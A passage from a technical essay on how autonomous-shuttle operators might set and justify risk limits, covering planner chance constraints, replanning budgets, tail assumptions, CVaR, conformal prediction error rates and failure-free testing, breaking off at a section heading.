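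The way a planner combines the risks of individual steps can also hide the total risk. Mustafa and colleagues ran three planners in parallel on a mobile robot, with per-step limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Of the plans whose estimated risk was below 0.05, the robot followed the one with the loosest limit. They defined estimated risk as the highest collision probability with any one pedestrian at any one of 20 steps. A plan with a probability of 0.04 at every step would pass, although its chance of a collision over all 20 steps would be 56% if the steps were independent. The robot rarely carries out such a plan to the end, because it makes a new one every 0.05 seconds.

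### What replanning does to the budget

Replanning usually makes a vehicle safer, because the vehicle can react to what the pedestrian actually does. But replanning can also make a limit on each plan's risk meaningless over a longer period. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a racing car that is allowed at most a 10% chance of crashing over two bends. The car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first bend at 100 mph or the second at 90 mph, and no chance at 70 mph.

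The car first plans to take the two bends at 100 mph and then 70 mph, which meets the 10% limit. If it survives the first bend, it replans with a new 10% allowance and takes the second at 90 mph. Its total chance of crashing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

A planner that looks N steps ahead and replans at every step can use up to N times the risk that the operator intended. Suppose the shuttle's planner looks 20 steps ahead in the 50-step encounter. Each plan's proportional share of the encounter's 5e-6 limit is 5e-6 × 20/50 = 2e-6. In the worst case, the planner uses all of this on the next step, then does the same after each replan. Over 50 steps, the total risk is 1e-4, twenty times the limit for the encounter.

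Huang and colleagues fix this by keeping an account. The planner starts with a budget, subtracts the risk of each action it takes, and brakes if no plan fits within the remainder. It also reserves enough of the budget to cover the risk of an emergency stop. They prove that the chance of a collision over T steps is then at most

ρ₀ + r·T,

where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and r is the amount added at each step. (They write δ for r.) This formula covers the common units. A limit per task has r = 0, and a limit on the rate has ρ₀ = 0. The shuttle operator could set ρ₀ = 5e-6 for an encounter, or choose r so that it adds up to 5e-5 an hour.

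A small risk allowance per step adds up quickly. In a demonstration on a real truck with simulated obstacles, Huang and colleagues set ρ₀ to 1e-5 and r to 1e-6, and the planner replanned 20 times a second. If each replan counts as a step, the allowance grows by 0.072 an hour, enough for one collision about every 14 hours. These settings were harmless in a short test but would give almost no protection in daily service.

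Their simulations also give a reason to distrust a loose limit that has caused no trouble so far. They ran each planner 1,000 times in a simulated trailer yard with one other vehicle and a limit of 0.01 collisions per 25-second task. A conventional replanning method collided in 0.1% of runs, and their own planner in 1.0%. The conventional method had exceeded the limit in the racing example but didn't here, because the scene had only one risky moment.

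Both planners kept the collision risk within the limit ε, but the new planner's risk reached that limit. Switching to it and leaving ε at 0.01 would cause ten times as many collisions, while reducing the navigation cost that the planner minimises by less than 1%. The trade-off looked better in a harder scene with a limit of 1e-6, where the new planner cut this cost by 9.6%, although 1,000 runs without a collision are too few to confirm that the limit was met. A lax ε does less harm while the planner is needlessly cautious, so the operator should recheck ε whenever the planning software improves.

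### How ε becomes a distance

The planner enforces ε by keeping a safety margin m from where it expects the pedestrian to be. If e is the prediction error towards the shuttle, the chance constraint is

P(e ≤ m) ≥ 1 − ε.

For an unbiased Gaussian (bell-shaped) error with standard deviation σ, the smallest margin that satisfies this is m = z·σ, where z is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability ε. If σ is 0.2 metres, the margin is 0.33 metres at ε = 0.05 and 0.88 metres at ε = 5e-6, so making the limit 10,000 times stricter adds only 0.55 metres.

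This is suspiciously easy because the calculation assumes a Gaussian distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. The table shows the same calculation for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation but more very large errors.

| ε | Gaussian margin | Heavy-tailed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 m | 0.27 m |
| 5e-6 | 0.88 m | 7.0 m |
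| 1e-7 | 1.04 m | 26 m |

At 0.05 the heavy-tailed margin is smaller than the Gaussian one, so the Gaussian assumption would look cautious in an experiment at that level. At 5e-6 the heavy-tailed margin is eight times larger. If the operator used the Gaussian margin of 0.88 metres and the errors were heavy-tailed, the violation probability would be about 0.0023, or 460 times the limit, and planning violations would cause about seven deaths a year instead of 0.015. An engineer with 100 recorded errors would probably not see any larger than 0.88 metres, because only about one in 430 would be.

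Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour defend the Gaussian assumption because it gives a formula that a computer can solve quickly, and because engineers often approximate sensor noise and other single-peaked errors this way. These reasons justify using it for typical errors, but not at a probability of one in 200,000. Pedestrians also make decisions, such as turning back for a dropped phone, which are poorly modelled as noise around the path of someone who keeps walking.

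Even when errors are Gaussian, the planner has to estimate the mean and σ from data. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour show that if the planner uses the estimated mean without adjustment, there is a 50% chance that the true violation probability is above ε, however many samples it has. With 100 samples the excess is usually modest. They enlarge the margin so that the constraint holds with a given confidence level, which someone must choose in addition to ε.

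Errors in σ matter more when ε is small. If the true σ is 0.25 metres instead of 0.2, the margin set for ε = 0.05 gives a violation probability of 0.09, almost twice the limit. The margin set for ε = 5e-6 gives 2e-4, about 40 times the limit.

A shuttle can't stay seven metres from every pedestrian in a town, so the operator may do better to make violations less deadly. If slowing down near people cut the share of violations that are fatal to 1 in 100,000, the limit on violations would rise to 5e-4 per encounter within the same death budget, and the heavy-tailed margin would shrink to 1.5 metres. The operator would also rely less on estimates of errors too rare to have been recorded.

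### The scenario method

Another approach is to replace the formula with samples. In the scenario method, the planner draws S possible futures and chooses a plan that is safe in all of them. The simplest case has only one number to choose, the margin, which the planner sets to the largest error in the sample. This margin is too small only if all S errors happened to be below the level that errors exceed with probability ε. The chance of that is (1 − ε)ˢ. To keep it below δ, the planner needs

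S ≥ ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

With δ = 0.05, that means 59 samples at ε = 0.05 and about 600,000 at ε = 5e-6.

Real plans have more than one adjustable number. If there are d of them and the problem is convex (any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed), a sufficient count is

S = (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + d).

A plan that sets steering and speed at each of 20 steps has d = 40 decision variables, so the scenario method requires about 1,700 samples at ε = 0.05 and 17 million at ε = 5e-6. Mustafa and colleagues' scenario-based planners replan 20 times a second. A planner can't process 17 million samples that often, so engineers may be tempted to choose a larger ε that their computer can handle.

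The method doesn't require a formula for the error distribution, but its result depends on where the samples come from. If they come from a Gaussian prediction model, 600,000 of them will give roughly the Gaussian margin again. The samples can reveal a heavy tail only if they come from recorded encounters or from a model that someone has checked against very rare events.

### Averaging the worst cases with CVaR

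A chance constraint counts a violation in the same way whether the shuttle passes slightly too close or hits someone at full speed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the losses in the worst fraction τ of cases. For a loss L, it is

CVaR_τ(L) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ VaR_u(L) du,

where VaR_u(L), the value at risk, is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most u.

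Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, propose limiting the CVaR of how far a robot strays outside the safe region. The advantage, as they argue, is that this limit can be used to identify plans that are rarely but extremely unsafe, which a limit on probability alone cannot.

Which plan looks safer can depend on τ. Suppose plan A loses 10 with probability 0.02, plan B loses 5 with probability 0.05, and both otherwise lose nothing.

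| Tail level τ | CVaR of plan A | CVaR of plan B | Lower tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 × 10/0.05 = 4 | 5 | A |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 | B |

The ranking changes at τ = 0.04, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer values on one side of 0.04 to those on the other. The choice depends on whether a rare large loss is worse than a more frequent small one. The same question arises when setting limits on accidents with many deaths.

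The parameter can be the fraction of cases in the tail or the fraction outside it, and the two conventions are easy to confuse. Zhitnikov and Indelman use the tail fraction but call it a "confidence level", which many readers would expect to be 0.95. If an engineer entered 0.95 into software that expects a tail fraction, the CVaRs of plans A and B would be 0.21 and 0.26, 19 times smaller than their values at 0.05. Almost any plan would then satisfy a cap that was meant to be strict.

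Zhitnikov and Indelman define CVaR slightly differently, as the average loss given that the loss is at least the value at risk. This agrees with the integral for continuous losses, but not for plans A and B. At τ = 0.05, plan A's value at risk is zero, so their formula averages over every outcome and gives 0.2 instead of 4.

For the shuttles, a cap on CVaR is equivalent to a cap on expected deaths if the loss is the number of deaths in an encounter, at most one. The planning budget allows 5e-9 deaths per encounter, so fatal encounters are a tiny part of the worst 5%. The CVaR is therefore the expected number of deaths divided by τ, or 5e-9/0.05 = 1e-7, which equals the hourly target only by coincidence.

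CVaR is more informative for losses that vary between ordinary encounters, such as the speed at which a shuttle passes someone. The operator could use it to discourage dangerous near misses, but would still need a separate calculation to relate it to deaths per hour.

### How planning researchers choose ε

The table lists limits from four planning papers, converted where necessary to the allowed probability of failure. The papers are a small convenience sample, so they can't show how common each kind of reason is.

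| Source and use | ε | Exposure unit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first simulation | 0.01 | 25-second task | Collisions are frequent enough to measure |
| Huang and colleagues, second simulation | 1e-6 | 25-second task | Similar to human drivers in trailer yards |
| Huang and colleagues, truck | 1e-5, plus 1e-6 per step | Task | None given |
| Ono and colleagues, reaching destinations | 0.01 | Flight | The user decides |
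| Ono and colleagues, storm and no-fly zones | 1e-5, 1e-6 or 1e-7 | Flight | The user decides |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | Time step | Proof of concept |
| Zhitnikov and Indelman, worked example | 0.3 | One step ahead | Illustration |

Most of these reasons justify choosing a value for an experiment, but not using the same value in a real vehicle. A researcher who wants to compare collision rates needs some collisions, and simulated ones hurt nobody.

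Only the comparison with trailer-yard drivers connects ε to an outside standard. Huang and colleagues say that 1e-6 corresponds to roughly one collision per year of operation. The arithmetic is right, since a million tasks of 25 seconds take about 6,900 hours, or 290 days of continuous driving. But they cite no data for the human rate. Matching that rate would also not be enough for the shuttles, because it comes to 1.4e-4 collisions an hour, almost three times the 5e-5 violations an hour that the planning budget allows.

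In the example by Ono and colleagues, the passengers of a small automated aircraft choose the acceptable risk of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The limit is 0.001% when the scenario is introduced and 0.0001% in the formal plan. It is later restated as a success rate above 99.99999%, which allows a failure rate of only 0.00001%. These discrepancies are probably slips and don't affect the method, but they show how easily a limit can change by a factor of ten when no calculation supports it. Leaving the choice to passengers is reasonable only for risks to themselves, and a no-fly zone may protect people on the ground, who have no say in the limit.

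Other authors expect the threshold to come from outside their methods. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, want the collision threshold to meet government regulations and describe it as "defined by the policymaker". Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, call theirs a "prespecified safety level". Their method builds a set of decisions that are all safe with at least the required probability, so the guarantee holds for any decision a planner picks from the set.

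This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves a gap for automated vehicles because policymakers may never supply ε. The EU's rules let the manufacturer define the overall criterion, and even the indicative figure is in deaths per hour. Only the manufacturer has all the numbers needed to convert the overall criterion into ε, so it should do the calculation and show it to the approval authority.

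Zhitnikov and Indelman study planning under partial observation, where a robot can't see its exact state and plans over a tree of possible future observations. A chance constraint can apply at every branching point of this tree. They write that the question of which level to use at each depth "has not been answered to the best of our knowledge", and for now they use the same level everywhere.

They object to a fixed level because the constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the robot plans further ahead, so they prefer to test each possible future situation separately. But a longer plan has more opportunities to fail. If each of 50 steps only has to be 95% safe, the plan passes every test and may still fail 92% of the time. Separate tests keep the constraint from tightening with the plan's length, but they give up control of the total risk, which the shuttle budget limits.

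Their other objection, that an average can hide a very dangerous case, is stronger. Suppose a robot may observe one of three equally likely things, and its chance of being safe is 10% in one case and 100% in the other two. The average is 70%, so the plan meets a 70% requirement. For the shuttles, an average violation probability of 5e-6 could consist of 999 harmless encounters and one with a probability of 0.005, perhaps with a child behind a parked van. The average is still the right quantity for counting deaths, but the operator should also limit the risk in the worst recognisable situations.

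*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach for controllers that learn by trial and error, which is to maximise a reward while keeping an expected cost below a specified threshold. Many training methods attach a multiplier λ to the threshold, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the penalty for violating it. The operator can check the threshold by looking at λ.

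If the reward is in money and the cost counts violations, λ is the money the operator would save by allowing one more violation. With one death per 1,000 violations and a death valued at 2.5 million, each violation causes an expected 2,500 of harm. At a λ of 500, the operator could prevent another violation for a fifth of the harm it causes, so the limit is too loose. At a λ of 100,000, the operator is paying 100 million per death prevented, and the council might prefer to spend that money on a safer crossing.

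The check works only if every violation adds equally to the cost, whenever it occurs. The standard formulation discounts later costs, so with a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 100 steps ahead counts as only 0.37 of one now. Discounting may be reasonable for fuel or travel time, but a pedestrian's death twenty seconds from now is as serious as one now, so the operator should count violations without a discount.

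## Choosing the error rate in conformal prediction

The planner and the pedestrian detector each get half of the shuttles' death budget. Conformal prediction is one way to limit the errors of a learned component like the detector. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and limits how often the set misses the true one. The user chooses that limit, called the miscoverage rate. From here on, α means the miscoverage rate, as it does in papers on the method, and "the target" means the tolerated 1e-7 deaths per hour.

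### How split conformal prediction works

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and n labelled examples that the model didn't train on. Suppose the detector gives each object ahead a probability of being a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or debris. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a procedure with three steps:

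1. Give each of the n examples a score that is high when the model found the true label unlikely. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new object, work out the score that each label would have, and put every label that scores at or below the threshold in the set.

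With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If an object has a probability of 0.6 for debris and 0.35 for pedestrian, its set is {debris, pedestrian}.

The proof assumes that the new example and the n calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. If it is among the k smallest, the true label is in the set, so

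P(the set contains the true label) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof doesn't require an accurate model, because a poor model produces larger prediction sets. It also works for any error rate α, whether 0.5, 0.1 or one in a million, because α only determines which score becomes the threshold. A proof of 90% coverage therefore doesn't justify choosing 90% over another level.

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) also gives an upper limit on coverage. If no two scores are equal, coverage is below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With plenty of data, the method therefore makes almost as many errors as the user allows. Setting α too high immediately raises the actual error rate by nearly the same amount, whereas an overcautious planner can stay well below a lax limit.

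### Losses other than a miss

A miss is a yes-or-no event, but some errors are worse than others. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies, describe an extension called conformal risk control. It works for any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the sets grow, such as the share of pedestrians in a crowd that the detector overlooks. A setting λ controls how large the sets are, and the method picks the smallest λ for which

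n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration examples. The second term allows for the new example having the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. A related method, risk-controlling prediction sets, keeps the expected loss below α with a chosen confidence level 1 − δ, so its users have two numbers to justify.

The shuttle operator could use conformal risk control to limit deaths directly. The detector's budget is 5e-8 deaths per hour, or 5e-9 per encounter. If the loss can be as high as one death, B is 1, and the second term alone exceeds the budget until the operator has about 200 million encounters, which the fleet would need 67 years to collect. If the operator could show that no miss has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, B would fall to 0.001 and 200,000 encounters could be enough. This is a stronger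 claim than an average of one death per 1,000 misses, and it would need evidence from crash research.

### What a rate of 0.1 would mean for the shuttles

To limit missed pedestrians, the operator should calibrate the detector only on encounters with pedestrians. Then α limits the share of pedestrians for whom the prediction set omits "pedestrian". Each shuttle has 10 encounters an hour, so α = 0.1 allows one missed pedestrian per hour. At one death per 1,000 misses, that is 1e-3 deaths per hour, 20,000 times the detector's budget. To stay within the budget, α must be at most 5e-6, the same limit per encounter as the planner's.

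| α | Missed pedestrians a year | Deaths a year | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300,000 | 300 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 150,000 | 150 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 30 | 99 |
| 5e-6 | 15 | 0.015 | 199,999 |

The operator should count misses per encounter, because the camera sees each pedestrian many times and the conformal guarantee covers one prediction at a time. If errors in successive frames were independent, an error rate of 0.1 would give a one in a million chance of missing someone in six frames running. But a detector that overlooks a dark coat in one frame will probably overlook it in the next, and the guarantee doesn't limit this dependence.

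The last column follows from step 2. If α is below 1/(n + 1), k is n + 1, but there are only n scores. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and puts every label in every set, so coverage is perfect but the shuttle has to treat every plastic bag as a possible pedestrian.

With exactly 199,999 encounters, the threshold is the largest score among them, so a single wrongly labelled recording could determine it. The fleet has that many encounters in 24 days, but someone would have to find and label every pedestrian, including those the detector missed. Encounters from 24 days in July also aren't exchangeable with those in January.

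The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases, so the true miss rate for any one calibration set can differ from α. Hullman and colleagues note that this deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, the true miss rate will usually be between 0.08 and 0.12, which is close enough for many uses. With 199,999 independent encounters and α = 5e-6, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 5e-6 and a 5% chance that it is above three times that. To be 95% confident that it is below 5e-6, the operator would need about 600,000 encounters with no score above the threshold, as many as the scenario method needed for the planner.

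### Coverage in the cases that matter

This coverage is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases. Conditional coverage would hold for each kind of case separately, but Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee it for every possible input without assumptions about the data. They also point out that applied papers sometimes mistakenly present conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

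The difference can be large in practice. Cina, Monzon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, used a neural network that grades narrowing of the spinal canal as normal, mild, moderate or severe. They randomly split MRI images of 1,689 spinal levels from 340 patients into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. Coverage for all grades combined was close to or above the promised level. The table shows coverage for moderate cases alone, 18% of the total, under three methods that use one threshold for all grades.

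| Promised coverage | Threshold on probability | Threshold on cumulative probability | Threshold on rank (top-k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 86% | 100% |
| 85% | 71% | 69% | 71% |
| 80% | 67% | 66% | 58% |

With a target coverage of 80%, the top-k method covered more than 95% of normal and mild cases, which offset its failures on moderate ones in the overall average. That average would not help a surgeon treating a moderate case.

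Calibrating each grade separately solved this problem, bringing coverage to about 80% in every grade, with smaller prediction sets on average than the cumulative method. But a guarantee for one set of groups doesn't apply to groups formed in other ways. When Cina and colleagues divided the results by position in the spine, coverage at the lowest position was 77%, below the promised 85%.

Each group also needs its own calibration data. If 1% of the shuttles' encounters happen in snow, the fleet has 30,000 snow encounters a year and would need almost seven years to collect 199,999. Without separate calibration, the detector could miss 4e-4 of pedestrians in snow and 1e-6 elsewhere and still average just under 5e-6, even though its miss rate in snow would be 80 times the limit. This is another reason to keep the shuttles off the road when it snows.

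Even perfect coverage wouldn't make the shuttles safe. The set {debris, pedestrian} covers a pedestrian, but if the planner acts only on the most likely label and that label is debris, the shuttle may keep driving. Most misses do no harm, and only one in 1,000 ends in a death. The safety case therefore has to explain what the planner does with each possible set and how often a miss is fatal before using α as a limit on harm.

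### How studies choose the rate

Three medical papers from 2026 state their reasons for α, and all of them are mainly about the size of the sets.

Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, predicted whether lung cancer patients would respond to treatment, using data from 27 patients whose response they could assess. They set the error rate α at 0.20 before the analysis because 0.05 or 0.10 would have produced many more prediction sets containing both "responder" and "non-responder".

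Fixing the error rate in advance was good practice, but the reason for choosing that rate concerns how often the tool gives a definite answer, not how much harm a wrong answer does. A doctor who trusts a wrong answer might stop a treatment that works or continue a toxic one that doesn't. These mistakes probably aren't equally bad, yet both count equally toward the error rate α.

The 20% rate also understates how often definite answers are wrong. A set with both answers can't miss, so every miss falls on a patient with a definite answer. Using data from before treatment, the best model gave 24 of the 27 patients a definite answer, and six of those answers (25%) were wrong. With so few patients, the difference between 20% and 25% could be chance, but when some sets contain both answers, the error rate is always higher among definite answers than among all patients. If a tool misses 20% of all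 patients and half of the sets contain both answers, 40% of the definite answers are wrong.

In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assign Portuguese death certificates one of 3,644 cause-of-death codes. They tried several error rates and chose 0.1 "after an initial analysis". They write that lower rates would have been more interesting but would have made the prediction sets much larger. At 0.1, most certificates got a single code. The rate is easier to defend here than in cancer treatment, because a wrong code distorts statistics but doesn't injure anyone, and human coders can review the suggestions. But the researchers don't mention the consequences of an error when they justify 0.1.

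Cina and colleagues tested error rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. They recommend 0.05 to 0.15 for diagnosis as a "good balance" between coverage and set size, but add that the choice depends on the context and the acceptable risk of misclassification. At 0.05, the top-k method returned all four grades for every image, so its sets always included the correct grade but were not useful. Top-k gives every image a set of the same size, so it can only become stricter by adding a grade to every set. With separate thresholds for each grade, the average set had 2.87 grades at a rate of 0.05 and 1.93 at 0.20.

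The sets were large partly because the network graded only 12% of mild cases and 13% of moderate ones correctly. A better network would give smaller sets at the same α, so anyone who picks α to keep the sets small is letting the model's quality determine how much error is tolerable. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2023 paper by Stutz and colleagues that does this openly, by choosing a coverage level that matches the model's accuracy. This is harmless for comparing methods, but in a safety case it would give a worse model a looser limit.

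Set size still matters somewhat, because a tool that lists every possible answer doesn't protect anyone. But if the sets are useless even at the highest tolerable α, the model isn't good enough for that use.

Three papers are too few to show how common such reasons are. The review by Ashby and colleagues covers 106 studies of language models and compares 30 methods across a range of error rates. Its main table lists each study's models, tasks, methods, datasets and metrics, but not its error rate or the reason for choosing it. Adding those two columns would be an easy way to find out whether a convention has formed and whether anyone has argued for it.

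### Choosing the rate after seeing the results

The standard guarantee holds only if the user fixes α before seeing the data, so trying several rates and keeping the one that gives convenient sets invalidates it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, compare choosing α afterwards to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until the result is statistically significant. In their example, a doctor gets seven possible diagnoses at 99% coverage, then lowers the coverage to 98% and gets three. Most doctors would prefer the shorter list, but the 98% guarantee no longer applies because the doctor chose that level after seeing the first list.

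In *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a later choice. They trained a network to recognise 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs. With a more lenient threshold for reporting an object, the network misses fewer objects but makes more false reports.

Each run used a sample of 300 or 500 calibration photographs. The chosen threshold was the one with the lowest sum of the two error rates on that sample. A standard formula then gave α, an upper limit on the share of objects that the network overlooks. If the threshold is chosen in advance, the true share should exceed α in at most 10% of runs. Over 20,000 runs, it exceeded α about 14% of the time, both with 300 photographs and with 500.

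This happens because a threshold can look good by luck, and the same luck makes its estimated error rate too low. The failure was modest, but the experiment used only one simple rule for picking the threshold. Someone who also tries different models, scores and rates has more chances to be misled by luck, and could see a larger failure.

Nguyen and colleagues solve the problem with a limit that holds for every threshold at once. In its simplest form, with confidence level 1 − δ,

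true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(e/δ)/(2n))

for all thresholds, so the user can pick any of them after seeing the data. With 500 photographs and δ = 0.1, the added margin is 5.7 percentage points.

They consider this margin too cautious for many practical problems and also propose a resampling method, which repeatedly draws samples from the calibration data, with replacement, and records how far the error rates move. The user can tighten the margin by ruling out some thresholds beforehand. With 500 photographs, the resulting limit was on average only about one percentage point looser than the invalid one, a small loss in return for being able to choose later. However, the resampling guarantee is exact only as the number of examples grows without limit.

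Neither version would help the shuttle operator. Getting the formula's margin down to 5e-6 would take 66 billion encounters, or about 22,000 years of service. If the calibration data contain no misses at the thresholds under consideration, the resamples won't either, so resampling gives a margin of zero. But the operator doesn't need to wait for test results to choose the error rate, because 5e-6 comes from the death budget.

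### E-values and what they guarantee

Gauthier and colleagues let the error rate α be chosen later by dividing the new score by the average of all n + 1 scores instead of ranking it. If the examples are exchangeable, this ratio averages exactly 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 is an e-variable, and its observed value is an e-value. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the ratio reaches 1/α is at most α. The method therefore keeps every label whose ratio is below 1/α. At α = 0.1, it drops a label only if the label's score is at least ten times the average.

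Now let the user pick the rate after seeing the calibration data and the new input, and call the chosen rate A. The guarantee becomes

E[P(miss | A)/A] ≤ 1.

On average, the true chance of a miss divided by the chosen rate is at most 1. This is weaker than a guarantee that the chosen rate holds each time. If a user picks 1% for half of the cases and 20% for the other half, the guarantee would permit no misses in the first half and a 40% miss rate in the second, because the ratios of 0 and 2 average 1. The sets would then miss 20% of the time overall, although the chosen rates average 10.5%.

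Gauthier and colleagues show that the overall miss rate is at most about the average chosen rate if the chosen rates don't vary much. They tested this on handwritten characters with 62 possible labels, choosing the rate so that each set had at most three or at most five labels. The limit held over 100 runs, which is too few to detect a small violation.

This suits the doctor who has time for only three diagnoses, because the tool can report the rate that goes with three. At a fixed rate, however, sets based on e-values are usually slightly larger than ordinary ones, and the difference is much greater at very low rates. With α = 5e-6, a label drops out only if its score is about 200,000 times the average. A score of one minus a probability can't exceed 1, so the average score would have to be below 5e-6 for any label to drop out. The detector would have to be almost completely certain of nearly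 every true label.

In their 2026 paper, Gauthier and colleagues go further and train a network to choose a rate for each case. It minimises the average of

set size + λ·A,

where the user sets λ. This moves the choice from α to λ, which may be easier to discuss because it is the number of extra labels worth accepting to avoid one miss. Suppose the doctor's lists of seven and three diagnoses are typical. Going from 99% to 98% coverage saves four diagnoses per patient and adds one miss per 100 patients, so it makes sense only if a miss is no worse than 400 unnecessary diagnoses on the lists. Doctors can argue about whether that is true. The paper also offers a procedure that picks λ to reach a desired average set size, but then convenience again decides how many misses are tolerable.

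Varying the error rate would be dangerous for the shuttles. A rule that keeps the prediction sets small has to allow more misses when detections are uncertain, such as at dusk or when a parked van hides part of a person. The planner may also have the least time to correct a mistake in those encounters.

### Deriving the rate from the decision

Hullman and colleagues question whether a coverage level is the right thing to choose. They call the relationship between coverage and decision makers' goals "murky". A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is most credible, so users need a strategy for choosing among them, and two users with the same set may act differently.

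A calibrated probability is easier to act on. (Calibrated means that events given a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time.) Suppose a death counts as a loss of 2.5 million, as before, so that missing a pedestrian means an expected loss of 2,500, and the delay from a needless stop counts as a loss of 0.05. The shuttle should then brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.05/2,500 = 2e-5, a threshold that doesn't depend on α. But calibrated probabilities are hard to get. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks' raw outputs are often badly calibrated, and that the strongest corrections can need impractical amounts of data. Conformal sets remain attractive because their guarantee doesn't depend on the network's probabilities being right.

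Other researchers keep the sets and look for the best way to act on them. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Kiyani and colleagues to take the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. This rule is optimal for someone who cares only about performance in a fraction 1 − α of cases. It does not account for cases where the true outcome is outside the set, which for a shuttle are the fatal ones.

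Wang and Dobriban therefore minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution that is consistent with the coverage level. Let M be the largest loss that an action can cause if the truth is in the set, and let O be the largest if it isn't. The worst distribution puts a probability of α on the outcome behind O if O is larger than M, and none otherwise. The worst expected loss is then

M + α·max(O − M, 0).

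Suppose the detector returns the set {debris}. If the shuttle drives on, M is 0 and O is 2,500. If it brakes, the loss is 0.05 either way. Under the earlier rule, the shuttle compares 0 with 0.05 and drives on, whatever α is. Under the new rule, it compares the worst expected loss of driving on, 2,500·α, with 0.05. At α = 0.1 that loss is 250, so the shuttle brakes. At α = 5e-6 it is 0.0125, so the shuttle drives on.

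The two options are equal at α = 2e-5. Above that rate, the shuttle would brake even when the set rules out a pedestrian, so the sets would be useless. This gives the operator an upper limit on α based on the decision rather than custom. The death budget requires a stricter rate of 5e-6, and the operator should use the stricter of the two.

The user still has to choose the error rate, α. Wang and Dobriban typically consider a small α, "such as 0.05", and design the sets to reduce the worst expected loss at the chosen rate. Their theory assumes that coverage holds for every kind of input, which they concede is generally impossible, and their practical algorithm guarantees only average coverage. They report fewer critical mistakes than with other rules in tests on medical diagnosis and safety-critical decisions. These results are a reason to use their rule once α is settled, but they don't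 show which α to choose.

Deriving α this way requires the costs of a needless stop and a missed pedestrian. The operator can estimate the cost of a stop from delays and passenger complaints. The cost of a miss follows from the value the council places on a death.

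## Checking whether the evidence can support the chosen level

The shuttle operator now has a limit for each component, but it still needs evidence that the whole service meets the target. From here on, α again means the tolerated accident rate, 1e-7 pedestrian deaths per operating hour. The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without killing anyone.

### The failure-free testing rule

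Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no deaths in T hours is then e^(−λT). The operator wants a test that a service with a rate of α or worse would pass with a probability of at most δ, so

e^(−αT) ≤ δ, which gives T ≥ ln(1/δ)/α.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The operator therefore needs 3/1e-7 = 30 million hours without a death, which would take the fleet 100 years.

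*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a shuttle service with a death rate above the target would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean the service is 95% likely to be safe. A safe service can also fail the test. If its true rate is half the target, the chance of 30 million hours without a death is only 22%, and at a tenth of the target it is 74%.

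If one death occurs, the condition becomes (1 + αT)·e^(−αT) ≤ δ, and the required test time rises to 47 million hours, or 158 years. With two deaths, it rises to 63 million hours, or 210 years. The operator must also decide in advance how many deaths the test allows. If it plans for none but extends the test to a total of 47 million hours after a death, a service exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

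The rule assumes that the shuttles and the town stay the same for a century and that failures don't cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the second assumption and finds that failures in consecutive tests require even more testing than the same number of failures spread out.

### Early results for software and cars

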